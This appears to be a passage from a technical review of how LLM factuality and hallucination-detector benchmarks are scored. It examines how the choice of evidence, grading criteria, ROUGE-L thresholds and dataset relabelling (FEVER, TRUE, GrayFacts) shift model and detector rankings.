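Unlike BeQu, which fixes the corpus and varies the model, *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) scores the same responses against different evidence. Its dataset, RiDiC, covers 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models, sorted by Wikipedia page views. The team split three models' responses into claims and scored them with a version of FActScore, first against the subject's own Wikipedia page and then with the top ten results of a Wikipedia search added. For obscure subjects, they also tried adding the pages that link to the subject's page.

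GPT-5 claimed that Tropical Storm Edouard brought localized flooding. The storm's page did not support this claim, but the search results did. The claim that Edouard never reached hurricane strength stayed unsupported until the team added the linking pages. The added evidence changed both labels from false to true without any change to the response.

| Share of claims supported | GPT-5, own page | GPT-5, with search | Llama 3 8B, own page | Llama 3 8B, with search |
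|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known rivers | 74% | 66% | 58% | 55% |
| Obscure rivers | 50% | 53% | 25% | 29% |
| Best-known disasters | 88% | 76% | 72% | 70% |
| Obscure disasters | 63% | 62% | 43% | 48% |
| Best-known cars | 77% | 67% | 53% | 52% |
| Obscure cars | 63% | 59% | 32% | 35% |

More evidence raised Llama's scores on obscure subjects, as one would expect if those subjects' own pages are short. Other scores fell, which is odd because adding documents shouldn't remove the support that a claim already had. The likely cause is that the grader, a small Llama model, receives only the five paragraphs that the software ranks highest. When the collection grows, less useful paragraphs can push out the one that supported the claim.

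GPT-5 stays ahead of Llama throughout, but its lead across all disasters shrinks from 20 points to 12 when the evidence includes search results. The choice of pages can even change which of two similar models scores higher. On moderately well-known cars, Qwen 2.5 7B was one point ahead of Llama with the subject's own page and two points behind with search, although differences this small may be noise.

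Search also reintroduces the same-name problem. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and among the rivers from which the team sampled, 3,293 names were not unique. Forecasters also reuse Atlantic storm names, so a search for one storm named Edouard may return pages about another, and some of the additional support could come from those pages. Braslavski and colleagues point out that using pages that link to an article avoids this problem, because a link leads to one particular article.

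The language of the source matters at least as much. When GPT-5 wrote about disasters in Chinese, the grader found support for 40% of the claims in the Chinese Wikipedia pages, compared with 66% in English. With search results added, the Chinese figure fell to 18%. Part of the gap may come from GPT-5 hallucinating more in Chinese, but Chinese Wikipedia also has less to check claims against, and the grader is stricter in Chinese. When the team translated the original FActScore claims and their evidence from English, the grader marked 53.9% of the claims as supported, while people had marked 61.7%. The two sets of subjects also differ, because the Chinese test left out those without a Chinese page.

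Whether even a single fact counts as correct can depend on the source. Wikipedia gave the length of the Chicago River as 156 miles, and Wikidata gave 1.6 miles. A model that had learned the correct figure would pass with one source and fail with the other.

### VERIFY and the "undecidable" label

VERIFY has a separate label for claims that graders can't settle. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to check responses to ordinary requests, such as travel plans and medical questions, where no single page is enough to check the whole response. A language model splits the response into units and sets aside those that make no checkable statement, such as questions and disclaimers. It rewrites the rest so that each can stand alone, searches Google in up to five rounds, and labels each unit supported, unsupported or undecidable.

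With U unsupported units, D undecidable units and V checkable units in total, a response's hallucination score is

H = (U + 0.5D) / √V.

A response with 25 checkable units, 3 of them unsupported and 4 undecidable, scores (3 + 4/2)/√25 = 1. The square root limits how much a response's length can dilute its errors, but it also means that H isn't a rate. A response four times as long with the same shares of unsupported and undecidable units would score 2.

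Some evidence supports the weight of 0.5. Two people researched 570 undecidable units by hand and found 57% of them factual. But the share was 68% for GPT-4o and 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, so using one weight for both somewhat underrates GPT-4o.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used H to choose the 1,000 prompts of their benchmark, FactBench, from a large set of real conversations. They compared models mainly by the share of supported units, as in FActScore, which counts an undecidable unit as a failure. One of their main findings, that factuality doesn't necessarily improve with model size, depends on this choice. Llama 3.1 405B scored 68.6% on the hardest prompts, while the much smaller 70B version scored 70.1%. But the larger model had a lower share of unsupported units. It scored lower because more of its units were undecidable, which they attribute to its frequent use of words such as "solid"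 and "well-known". For example, the smaller model called a book a guide to the basics of the Debian operating system, and VERIFY rated the claim supported. When the larger model called the same book a solid foundation for understanding those basics, VERIFY rated the claim undecidable.

If undecidable units didn't count, the ranking would depend on how much lower the larger model's unsupported share was. A drop from 10% to 9.7% would be just enough to put it ahead on the hardest prompts. Factcheck-GPT, another grader in the study, relies on a language model's memory when it finds no evidence, and it scored the larger model about a point above the smaller one on those prompts. The finding is therefore better evidence about how the 405B model writes than about how much it gets wrong.

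The four graders in the study also gave very different scores to the same model. On the hardest prompts, GPT-4o's responses scored 57% with FActScore's method and Wikipedia, 67% with a method that used Google, 76% with VERIFY and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. The graders split the text into units of different sizes, so the evidence rule accounts for only part of this range. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked last of four models with FActScore's method and second with VERIFY.

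People labelled 4,467 units to test the graders, and two labellers agreed on 86% (kappa 0.57). They used only two labels, "factual" and "other", with "other" covering everything refuted or undetermined. Their labels can therefore show that VERIFY is right to withhold support from a claim, but not whether "unsupported" or "undecidable" was the better label.

### What each treatment assumes

Each way of counting an unverifiable claim amounts to a guess about how often such claims are true. FActScore and BeQu's precision count them all as failures, as if none were true. Leaving them out gives the same score as assuming that they are true as often as the claims the grader could settle. A half weight, which VERIFY uses in H, assumes that half are true. Applied to BeQu's labels, the three rules give these precision scores:

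| Treatment of neutral statements | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 39% | 45% |
| Counted as half right | 68% | 63% |
| Left out | 91% | 71% |

Gemini 3 Flash comes out ahead if more than about 27% of both models' neutral statements are true. Nobody has measured that share for BeQu. In VERIFY it was 57%, but for other models and other kinds of text. Min and colleagues found that only 10% of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people were true, but they counted contradicted claims as unsupported too.

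Counting every unverifiable claim as wrong makes sense if the aim is to reward models for claims that a reader can check. But it overstates how often models that write in detail are wrong, while leaving such claims out understates the error rate of models that invent things nobody has written about. Giving these claims half weight is the least bad of the three options when nothing else is known. A better method is to have people research a sample of each model's unverifiable claims, as Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did for four models, and use the share that are true as that model's weight. BeQu's three labels make the rough recalculation above possible, but a single precision score, which is all some benchmarks publish, does not.

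## Labels used to test hallucination detectors

Researchers also use labelled answers to test hallucination detectors, which estimate how likely an answer is to be false without seeing the gold answer. The simplest detector, perplexity, measures how improbable the words of an answer are according to the model that generated it. Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. Other detectors look for patterns in the model's internal activations.

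In the usual test, a model answers questions from a set such as TriviaQA, and an automatic rule compares each answer with the gold answer and labels it correct or hallucinated. Researchers then measure how well the detector's scores separate the two groups, usually with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the rule labels many correct answers as hallucinated, a detector can raise its AUROC by giving those answers high scores.

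### ROUGE-L and its thresholds

Much of this work uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap from 2004 that was meant for grading summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the response n and the gold answer g, then precision is L/n, recall is L/g, and their harmonic mean is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + g).

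Suppose a question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the gold answer is "1813". The response "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has 12 words and shares one with the gold answer, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15. Researchers turn such scores into labels by choosing a threshold and calling every answer that scores below it a hallucination. With a threshold of 0.3 and a one-word gold answer, a correct response avoids that label only if it has five words or fewer.

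False answers can also be counted as correct. If a television season had 24 episodes and the model answers "23 episodes", one of the two words matches the reference answer, so the score is 0.5.

Valjakka and colleagues list the rules that five detector studies used in 2024 to label responses. One required a ROUGE-L score above 0.3, two required more than 0.5, and a fourth required at least 0.5. "23 episodes", which scores exactly 0.5, would therefore be a hallucination in two of these studies and correct in the other two. Two of the five also used the similarity between embeddings (numerical representations) of the response and the gold answer, one with a threshold of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. The fifth study asked GPT-4 whether the response meant the same as the gold answer.

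### What happened when the labels changed

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much detector scores depend on how answers are labelled. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled each answer twice, once by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once by prompting GPT-4o mini to grade it.

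To see which labels were better, three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. Against their judgements, ROUGE-L had a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.96 in finding hallucinations, and the prompted grader had a precision of 0.74 and the same recall. Only one set of counts fits these figures and the published agreement rates. In that set, people found 70 hallucinations. ROUGE-L labelled 67 of them as hallucinated, along with 100 other answers. The prompted grader also found 67, but wrongly labelled 24 other answers.

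The sample overstates ROUGE-L's usual error rate because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed. Over the three full datasets, ROUGE-L's precision was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama, with the prompted grader's labels taken as correct. Even there, the prompted grader accepted roughly a third of the answers that ROUGE-L labeled as hallucinations.

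These are the AUROC scores of seven methods on Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, with each method's rank among the nine tested:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Prompted grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the answer | 0.934 (1st) | 0.634 (6th) |
| Effective rank (internal activations) | 0.925 (2nd) | 0.678 (2nd) |
| EigenScore (internal activations) | 0.873 (4th) | 0.669 (3rd) |
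| Perplexity | 0.852 (5th) | 0.584 (7th) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 (6th) | 0.729 (1st) |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 (7th) | 0.645 (4th) |
| LogDet (internal activations) | 0.628 (8th) | 0.508 (9th) |

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% fall in perplexity's score, calculated by dividing the drop by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%. Comparing margins above 0.5 is more useful, since a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Perplexity scored 0.352 above that level with ROUGE-L labels and 0.084 above it with the grader's.

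The ranking of the methods changed too. Semantic entropy rose from sixth to first, and measuring the answer's length fell from first to sixth. For Llama's answers to Natural Questions, semantic entropy also rose, from fifth to first, and length fell from first to seventh.

On Llama's answers, the average score over the three datasets rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy and from 0.547 to 0.617 for length-normalized entropy. The claim that ROUGE-L makes detectors look better than they are therefore holds for most detectors on Mistral's answers, but not for all of them on Llama's.

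The weakest scores may also be too high. No AUROC score in the paper is below 0.5, but twelve of the scores for prompts without examples are at most 0.52. With so many scores this close to 0.5, some should have fallen below it by chance, so the team probably reversed the direction of any detector that did worse than guessing.

### Why length reorders the detectors

Answer length works so well as a detector under ROUGE-L labels because those labels mostly reflect length. ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8% of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, while the prompted grader accepted 39%. Most of the correct answers that ROUGE-L rejected were too long, so a detector could get a high score by flagging long answers. Several detectors' scores correlate strongly with length, including EigenScore's, with correlations of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

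Janiak and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which makes the answers longer without changing their claims. On Natural Questions, AUROC with ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. The link between length and hallucination is not only an artefact, however, because hallucinated answers also tended to be longer when the prompted grader supplied the labels, and length alone still scored 0.634.

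Random labelling errors would do less damage. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if each label has a probability p of being wrong, regardless of the answer, then

noisy AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

If one label in ten is wrong, detectors with true scores of 0.80 and 0.70 get 0.74 and 0.66. The gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, just as the gap between models shrinks when a grader makes the same errors on all of them. These figures are exact only if correct and hallucinated answers are equally common, but the detectors' order stays the same either way.

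*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ranking of detectors can be wrong when labelling errors correlate with a detector's scores. One common detector multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so a longer answer looks more uncertain. ROUGE-L also scores longer answers lower, and when it wrongly marks one as incorrect, the detector's high uncertainty is counted as a success.

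One study tested eight hallucination detectors against seven labelling rules and had people label 450 answers. Using an answer's length alone as a detector was competitive with the real detectors when the labels were based on word overlap or embeddings, but it ranked last when language models assigned the labels. The language models' labels also agreed best with people's. ROUGE-L recall doesn't penalize long answers, because it divides by the length of the gold answer only, but it accepts an answer that lists several guesses as long as one is right.

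A researcher who can choose the labelling rule can make a weak detector look strong. When Ielanskyi and colleagues judged detectors against the average of several prompted graders, perplexity ranked among the top three of 14 methods in 12.5% of their tests. Under the rule that favoured it most, the share rose to 44%. The share for answer length rose from 31% to 56% under the rule that favoured it most. They recommend averaging over several graders and prompts, because using four graders instead of one halves the random variation in a detector's score.

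Prompted graders can also be biased. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same language model grades the answers and forms part of the detector, its mistakes will appear in both the labels and the detector's predictions and raise the detector's score.

### Refusals can reverse a ranking

Detector studies also differ in how they label refusals. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations, while *CHORD* (2026) uses a language model to sort answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, then groups the abstentions with the correct answers. A detector of uncertainty should give a refusal a high uncertainty score, so its measured performance is better under Janiak and colleagues' rule than under *CHORD*'s.

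The choice can affect how the answering models compare as well. When Janiak and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 Natural Questions and Mistral refused 117. Their accuracy figures give these hallucination rates:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 71.9% | 79.1% |
| Prompted grader, refusals counted as hallucinations | 70.8% | 64.2% |
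| Prompted grader, refusals not counted as hallucinations | 51.6% | 61.0% |

Llama ranks ahead of Mistral under ROUGE-L. Mistral moves ahead when the prompted grader replaces ROUGE-L, and Llama moves ahead again when the rule for refusals changes. Mistral answered more questions correctly, but Llama gave fewer false answers.

### Reference faithfulness and factual correctness

A prompted grader also needs a definition of hallucination, and many definitions cover both false and unsupported answers. *CrossHallu* (2026), a study of detectors in Arabic and English, labels an answer as hallucinated if it is "factually incorrect, fabricated, or unsupported" relative to the question or gold answer. GPT-4o and a human annotator agreed on 91% of the labels (kappa 0.82), so they applied the rule in much the same way. The agreement doesn't show how they would label a true statement that the gold answer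 doesn't support.

Valjakka and colleagues separate the two ideas formally. Let R be the gold answers to a question and c a claim in the response. R ⊨ c means that the gold answers give enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that they contradict it. The two criteria are:

*Reference faithfulness:* the response is hallucinated if it contains a claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.

Under the *factual correctness* definition, a response is hallucinated if it contains a claim c that R contradicts (R ⊨ ¬c), or a specific, checkable claim that is false.

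The table applies both to the Varnik question, where the gold answer is "Tallinn" and the true year of death is 1911.

| Response | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | not hallucinated | not hallucinated |
| Tallinn, the capital of Estonia | hallucinated | not hallucinated |
| Tallinn, in 1914 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Tartu | hallucinated | hallucinated |
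| I don't know | not hallucinated | not hallucinated |

The criteria differ only on the second response, which adds something true that isn't in the gold answer. Benchmarks with one-word gold answers produce many such cases, because language models tend to add explanations to their answers.

Faithfulness is the right criterion for a summary, which should contain only what its source supports, but on a trivia question it penalizes a model for giving a full answer. The factual criterion still penalizes a true response that contradicts a wrong or outdated gold answer.

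### Seven graders and 900 answers

To measure the difference, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered all 300. One annotator labelled the 900 answers by the factual criterion and could search the web when the gold answer wasn't enough to judge a claim.

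Seven language models then graded the same answers. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the gold answer contradicts or doesn't support, and it forbids outside knowledge. Under the factual prompt, a true claim is not a hallucination even if it is missing from the gold answer. This prompt also gives the grader a series of yes-or-no questions to follow. A third prompt with more detailed instructions did not consistently improve on the factual prompt.

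The study reports each grader's bias, which is its hallucination rate minus the human one. Adding the bias to the human rate gives the rate that a benchmark using that grader would have published:

| Grader and criterion | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator, factual | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 79.3% | 81.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual | 37.7% | 47.0% | 58.7% |
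| GPT-5 mini, faithfulness | 57.3% | 67.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, factual | 34.7% | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 44.7% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual | 35.7% | 44.3% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, factual | 22.3% | 20.7% | 12.7% |

With GPT-5.4 as the grader, changing the criterion lowered Mistral's hallucination rate by 40 percentage points without any change to its answers. Testing a detector with the first set of labels would be nearly meaningless because only three of Mistral's 300 answers count as correct, so the detector's AUROC would depend on how it scored those three.

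GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 received the same faithfulness prompt, but their rates for Mistral differ by 45 points. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed the prompt literally, since almost any full sentence contains something a one-word gold answer doesn't support. Claude was more lenient, which brought it closer to the human labels. But those labels followed the other criterion, so matching them more closely doesn't make Claude the better grader of faithfulness.

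Llama 3 8B made the opposite error as a grader, missing 260 of the 401 hallucinations with the factual prompt. It had passed all six simple test cases that Valjakka and colleagues used to check whether graders understood the prompt. The factual prompt supplies no documents, so a grader has to check any additional claims against facts it learned in training, and a model this small has probably learned too few.

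### Separating the criterion from the prompt's structure

The factual prompt was longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which could have explained its better results. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote two more prompts, a structured one for faithfulness and a short one for factual correctness. GPT-5 mini graded all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. According to the human labels, the hallucination rate across all the answers was 44.6%.

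| Criterion | Prompt | Kappa with the human labels | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | short | 0.41 | 72.7% |
| Faithfulness | structured | 0.31 | 78.1% |
| Factual correctness | short | 0.71 | 43.8% |
| Factual correctness | structured | 0.74 | 44.1% |

The grading criterion accounted for nearly all the difference in kappa. Using a structured prompt raised kappa by at most 0.03 when the criterion was factual correctness and lowered it by 0.10 when the criterion was faithfulness, presumably because the grader applied that unwanted criterion more strictly. The short factual correctness prompt needed only one additional sentence, about true information that is missing from the gold answer.

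In another experiment, the team changed the answers instead of the prompt. They took 140 answers that two annotators had both judged free of hallucinations and had a language model delete everything except the core answer. They excluded two answers that the cuts had damaged. The average length of the other 138 fell from 48 words to 16. With the short faithfulness prompt, GPT-5 mini had labeled 53% of the full answers as hallucinated, but it labeled only 23% of the shortened ones that way. One full answer said that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, "the capital of the Australian state of Victoria", while the gold answer was just "Melbourne". True additions account for more than half of the false labels, but something else must explain why 23% of the shortened answers were still labeled as hallucinated.

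### How ROUGE-L reversed the ranking

People found that Gemma hallucinated least and Mistral most. The GPT-5 graders and Claude agreed with this order under both criteria, even when their rates were far too high. ROUGE-L gave the opposite order:

| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations by human label, out of 300 | 114 | 134 | 153 |
| Hallucinations that ROUGE-L missed | 46 | 68 | 81 |
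| Other answers that ROUGE-L called hallucinated | 26 | 25 | 12 |
| ROUGE-L total | 94 (31.3%) | 91 (30.3%) | 84 (28.0%) |

The reason is that Valjakka and colleagues chose a threshold for each model to maximize agreement with the human labels, instead of using the published thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5. They tested each threshold on answers they had not used to choose it. The thresholds were about 0.07 for Gemma and Llama and 0.03 for Mistral, whose answers were longer.

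Long correct answers can pass only if the threshold is low, but a low threshold also lets long false answers pass. A response of n words that shares only one word with a gold answer of g words scores 2/(n + g). With a threshold of 0.03, it passes if the two texts total no more than 66 words. A false answer of 60 words can therefore count as correct because it shares the word "the" with the gold answer. With a threshold of 0.07, the limit is 28 words. Mistral hallucinated most but had the most lenient threshold, and ROUGE-L missed more than half of Mistral's hallucinations.

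A fixed threshold errs in the other direction, labelling too many answers as hallucinations. In the Natural Questions test by Janiak and colleagues, without worked examples in the prompt, a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 gave hallucination rates of 92% for Mistral and 76% for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompted grader gave rates of 61% and 57%. ROUGE-L thus widened the gap between the models from four points to 16, to the disadvantage of Mistral, whose answers were longer. The thresholds explain why one study found that ROUGE-L detects too many hallucinations and the other found that it detects too few.

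ROUGE-L reverses the human ranking of Gemma and Mistral by only ten answers out of 300. This difference is within sampling error, so another set of questions might restore the human order. Chance is much less likely to explain why the 13-point gap that people found disappears under ROUGE-L.

### Errors that remain with better labels

All the human rates come from one annotator. A second annotator labelled a third of the answers and disagreed with the first on about one in ten of them. No one labelled the answers by the faithfulness criterion, so the study can't show how well any grader measures faithfulness. The three answering models are small and old. Leading models make fewer mistakes, so true additions could make up a larger share of what a faithfulness grader labels as hallucinated.

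Even the best graders disagreed with the annotator more often on long answers. With the factual prompt, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. They disagreed on 20% to 23% of the 258 answers that hit the length limit and stopped mid-text. Some of these disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes, since long answers are harder for people to check too.

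Labelling errors that become more common as answers get longer can change how detectors rank, since many detectors are sensitive to length. Valjakka and colleagues did not test any detectors, so the size of this effect is unknown. Their 900 labelled answers are public, and anyone could use them to compare the ranking of detectors under the human labels with the ranking under each grader's labels.

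## Relabelled fact-verification datasets and annotator disagreement

Researchers usually test automatic graders against human labels, but those labels contain mistakes too, and people sometimes disagree about a label for good reasons. Both problems affect fact-verification datasets, in which each item pairs a claim with a source text and a label for whether the text supports the claim. Researchers use these datasets to train and test the graders that score biographies and other open-ended text.

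### "Shakira is Canadian"

For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", using only Wikipedia as evidence. A Wikipedia sentence calls Shakira a Colombian singer, but Thorne and colleagues wanted the claim "Shakira is Canadian" labelled "not enough info", because a person can hold two citizenships. Only a more explicit statement, such as one that Canada had denied her citizenship, would refute the claim.

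This label follows from a convention. Another team could reasonably decide that calling someone Colombian implies that she isn't Canadian, and label the claim "refuted" instead. FEVER's annotators added several rules of this kind. For example, an article that calls someone an actor doesn't refute the claim that he was a lawyer, but a sentence that names a different birthplace does refute a claim about where he was born, because a person has only one birthplace. A model that doesn't apply these rules will sometimes lose points for a sensible answer.

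A labelling mistake, by contrast, breaks the dataset's own rules. FEVER's guidelines contain one in a worked example, which labels "John McCain is a conservative" as refuted even though the two sentences given as evidence support it. One says that he was the Republican nominee, and the other says that the party's ideology is conservatism.

Other claims are ambiguous. "David Beckham was with United" probably refers to Manchester United, but Wikipedia has articles on many other things called United, including an airline. Annotators flagged 6.6% of the claims as too vague or ambiguous, and FEVER excludes them. Relabelling can fix mistakes, and publishing a rule lets a model follow a convention, but neither resolves the ambiguity in a claim like this one.

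FEVER has few wrong labels by its own rules. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 items and found four mislabelled (1.8%). When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. Some claims have no stable label even under clear rules, because Wikipedia pages contradict each other. For example, one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another ranked it 42nd.

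### Using models to find suspect labels

Checking a whole dataset by hand is expensive, so researchers now use language models to pick out the labels most worth checking. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 160 items from each of four datasets in TRUE, a collection whose labels record whether a generated text is consistent with a source text.

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 labelled every item with four different prompts, and the team averaged the probabilities the models gave each label. When the more probable label differed from the original, two of the researchers labelled the item as experts. They worked independently, without seeing the original label or the models' label, and then discussed any disagreements. Their decision became the new label, and all other items kept the original.

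In one item from BEGIN, a set of dialogue responses, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The response, "She is the nominee in 2016", was originally labelled inconsistent. A paraphrase in PAWS had the opposite problem. It changed a man's "twin Charles" to "twin father Charles" but was originally labelled consistent.

| Dataset | Task | Models disputed the label | Experts changed the label | Share of disputes the models won |
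|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | news summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

These rates work out to 84 changed labels out of 640 (13%). The models had disagreed with about 182 labels, and the experts kept more of these than they changed. Disagreement from the models therefore justifies checking a label, but not changing it automatically. The models were more reliable when they were confident. The experts agreed with them in over two thirds of the cases where the models gave their own answer a probability above 95%.

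Nahum and colleagues also compared how well different labellers agree:

| Labellers | Items | Agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, before discussion | 222 | 75.7% | 0.49 |
| Two experts, after discussion | 222 | 93.2% | 0.85 |
| Three crowd workers per item | 400 | 60.5% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 with four prompts | 640 | 85.3% | 0.71 |
| PaLM 2 with four prompts | 640 | 87.7% | 0.75 |
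| Four different models | 640 | 77.5% | 0.52 |

The paper concludes that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 come close to expert agreement. But their kappas measure how consistently each model answers differently worded prompts, and a model can consistently repeat the same mistake. The four models' kappa in the last row is a fairer comparison with people. On the disputed items, which were harder, it fell to 0.39, below the experts' 0.49 before discussion.

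The crowd workers did so badly partly because they had no training, and the team rejected nearly half of their submissions. The original labellers of MNBM, BEGIN and VitaminC had an agreement score of about 0.7, yet 8% to 21% of the sampled labels in those datasets were wrong. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, because labellers can miss the same detail. When the two experts discussed their disagreements, 69% of the label changes were from consistent to inconsistent, usually because one expert had noticed a discrepancy that the other had missed.

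### Model scores after the corrections

The corrected labels raised the scores of all the prompted language models, but not those of two small classifiers that the team had trained on other items from the same datasets. These are the results for seven of the nine models, with their AUROC ranks:

| Model | AUROC, original labels | AUROC, corrected labels | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected |
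|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 (3rd) | 0.93 (1st) | 73% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 (4th) | 0.91 (4th) | 74% | 83% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.81 (6th) | 0.91 (3rd) | 71% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 (7th) | 0.86 (6th) | 52% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.75 (8th) | 0.85 (7th) | 62% | 68% |
| NLI model (trained classifier) | 0.93 (1st) | 0.91 (2nd) | 87% | 87% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (trained classifier) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.80 (8th) | 76% | 73% |

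DeBERTa-v3 fell from second to eighth, probably because it had learned to repeat errors in the original labels, and those errors had counted as correct answers before the relabelling. The experts judged 58% of the items whose labels changed to be consistent, but DeBERTa-v3 called only 36% of them consistent, about the same share as it did for the other items.

Relabelling changes the top-ranked model on AUROC, where GPT-4 overtook the NLI model, but not on accuracy, where the NLI model still leads by four points. There is strong evidence that language models do better on these tasks than the old labels suggested, but weaker evidence that they do best.

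### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

The experts in that study disagreed at first on about a quarter of the items, but they settled nearly every dispute with one of two labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) instead kept ambiguous items separate. They collected 1,749 items from 14 fact-verification benchmarks and had four models judge whether each document supported its claim. At least one model disagreed with the label on about 40% of the items. Another model then assessed the written reasoning behind these verdicts for completeness, logic and faithfulness, which left 344 candidates.

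Two annotators read each candidate along with the model's reasoning. They said whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable. Their answers matched on only 52% of the candidates, so the team reviewed many of the mismatches to remove simple slips. The final results were:

| Result | Items | Share of candidates | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
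| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

The 159 ambiguous items form a dataset called GrayFacts. The other 1,590, including the 117 with corrected labels, form ClearFacts. The proportions of ambiguous and mislabelled items don't describe the original benchmarks, because Seo and colleagues first discarded the roughly 42% of claims that a language model classified as unverifiable.

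They scored nine fact-checking models by macro F1, which calculates F1 for each label and averages the two. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | All items, original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
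| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

The only real change in the ranking is that MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell behind three larger general models. Treating macro F1 as accuracy gives a rough idea of the cause. Removing only the ambiguous items would have raised o1 from 73% to about 79% and MiniCheck from 73% to about 78%. Correcting the 117 labels and keeping the ambiguous items would have had a similar effect on both models, and either change is enough to put o1 ahead.

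Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by cause. The largest groups were missing context (38%) and wording with several meanings (30%). In one item, a reader has to know that the "Red Devils" and "United" are both Manchester United. Another 20% depend on whether the labeller may use knowledge that isn't in the document, such as that H₂O is water, and 10% depend on rounding, such as whether "1000" matches "1000.3". A written rule could settle most of the items in these last two groups, so about 30% of GrayFacts is better described as lacking a labelling convention than as truly ambiguous.

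The models' behaviour also suggests that much of the dispute is about how strict to be. The share of GrayFacts claims that o1 judged to be supported fell from about 86% with no examples to about 60% with nine worked examples in the prompt.

### Errors that the models miss

Both studies rechecked only labels that conflicted with a model's output, so their error rates are lower bounds, like the one from Vendrow and colleagues' check of older benchmarks. The new labels may also favour the models used to select items for checking.

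In the data from Nahum and colleagues, each item has only two possible labels, so a correction could only turn an error by the pair of flagging models into a right answer. The pair agreed with about 72% of the original labels and 85% of the corrected ones. If 5% of the 458 unchecked labels were also wrong, the dataset's error rate would be 17% instead of 13%, and the pair's accuracy would be 81% instead of 85%.

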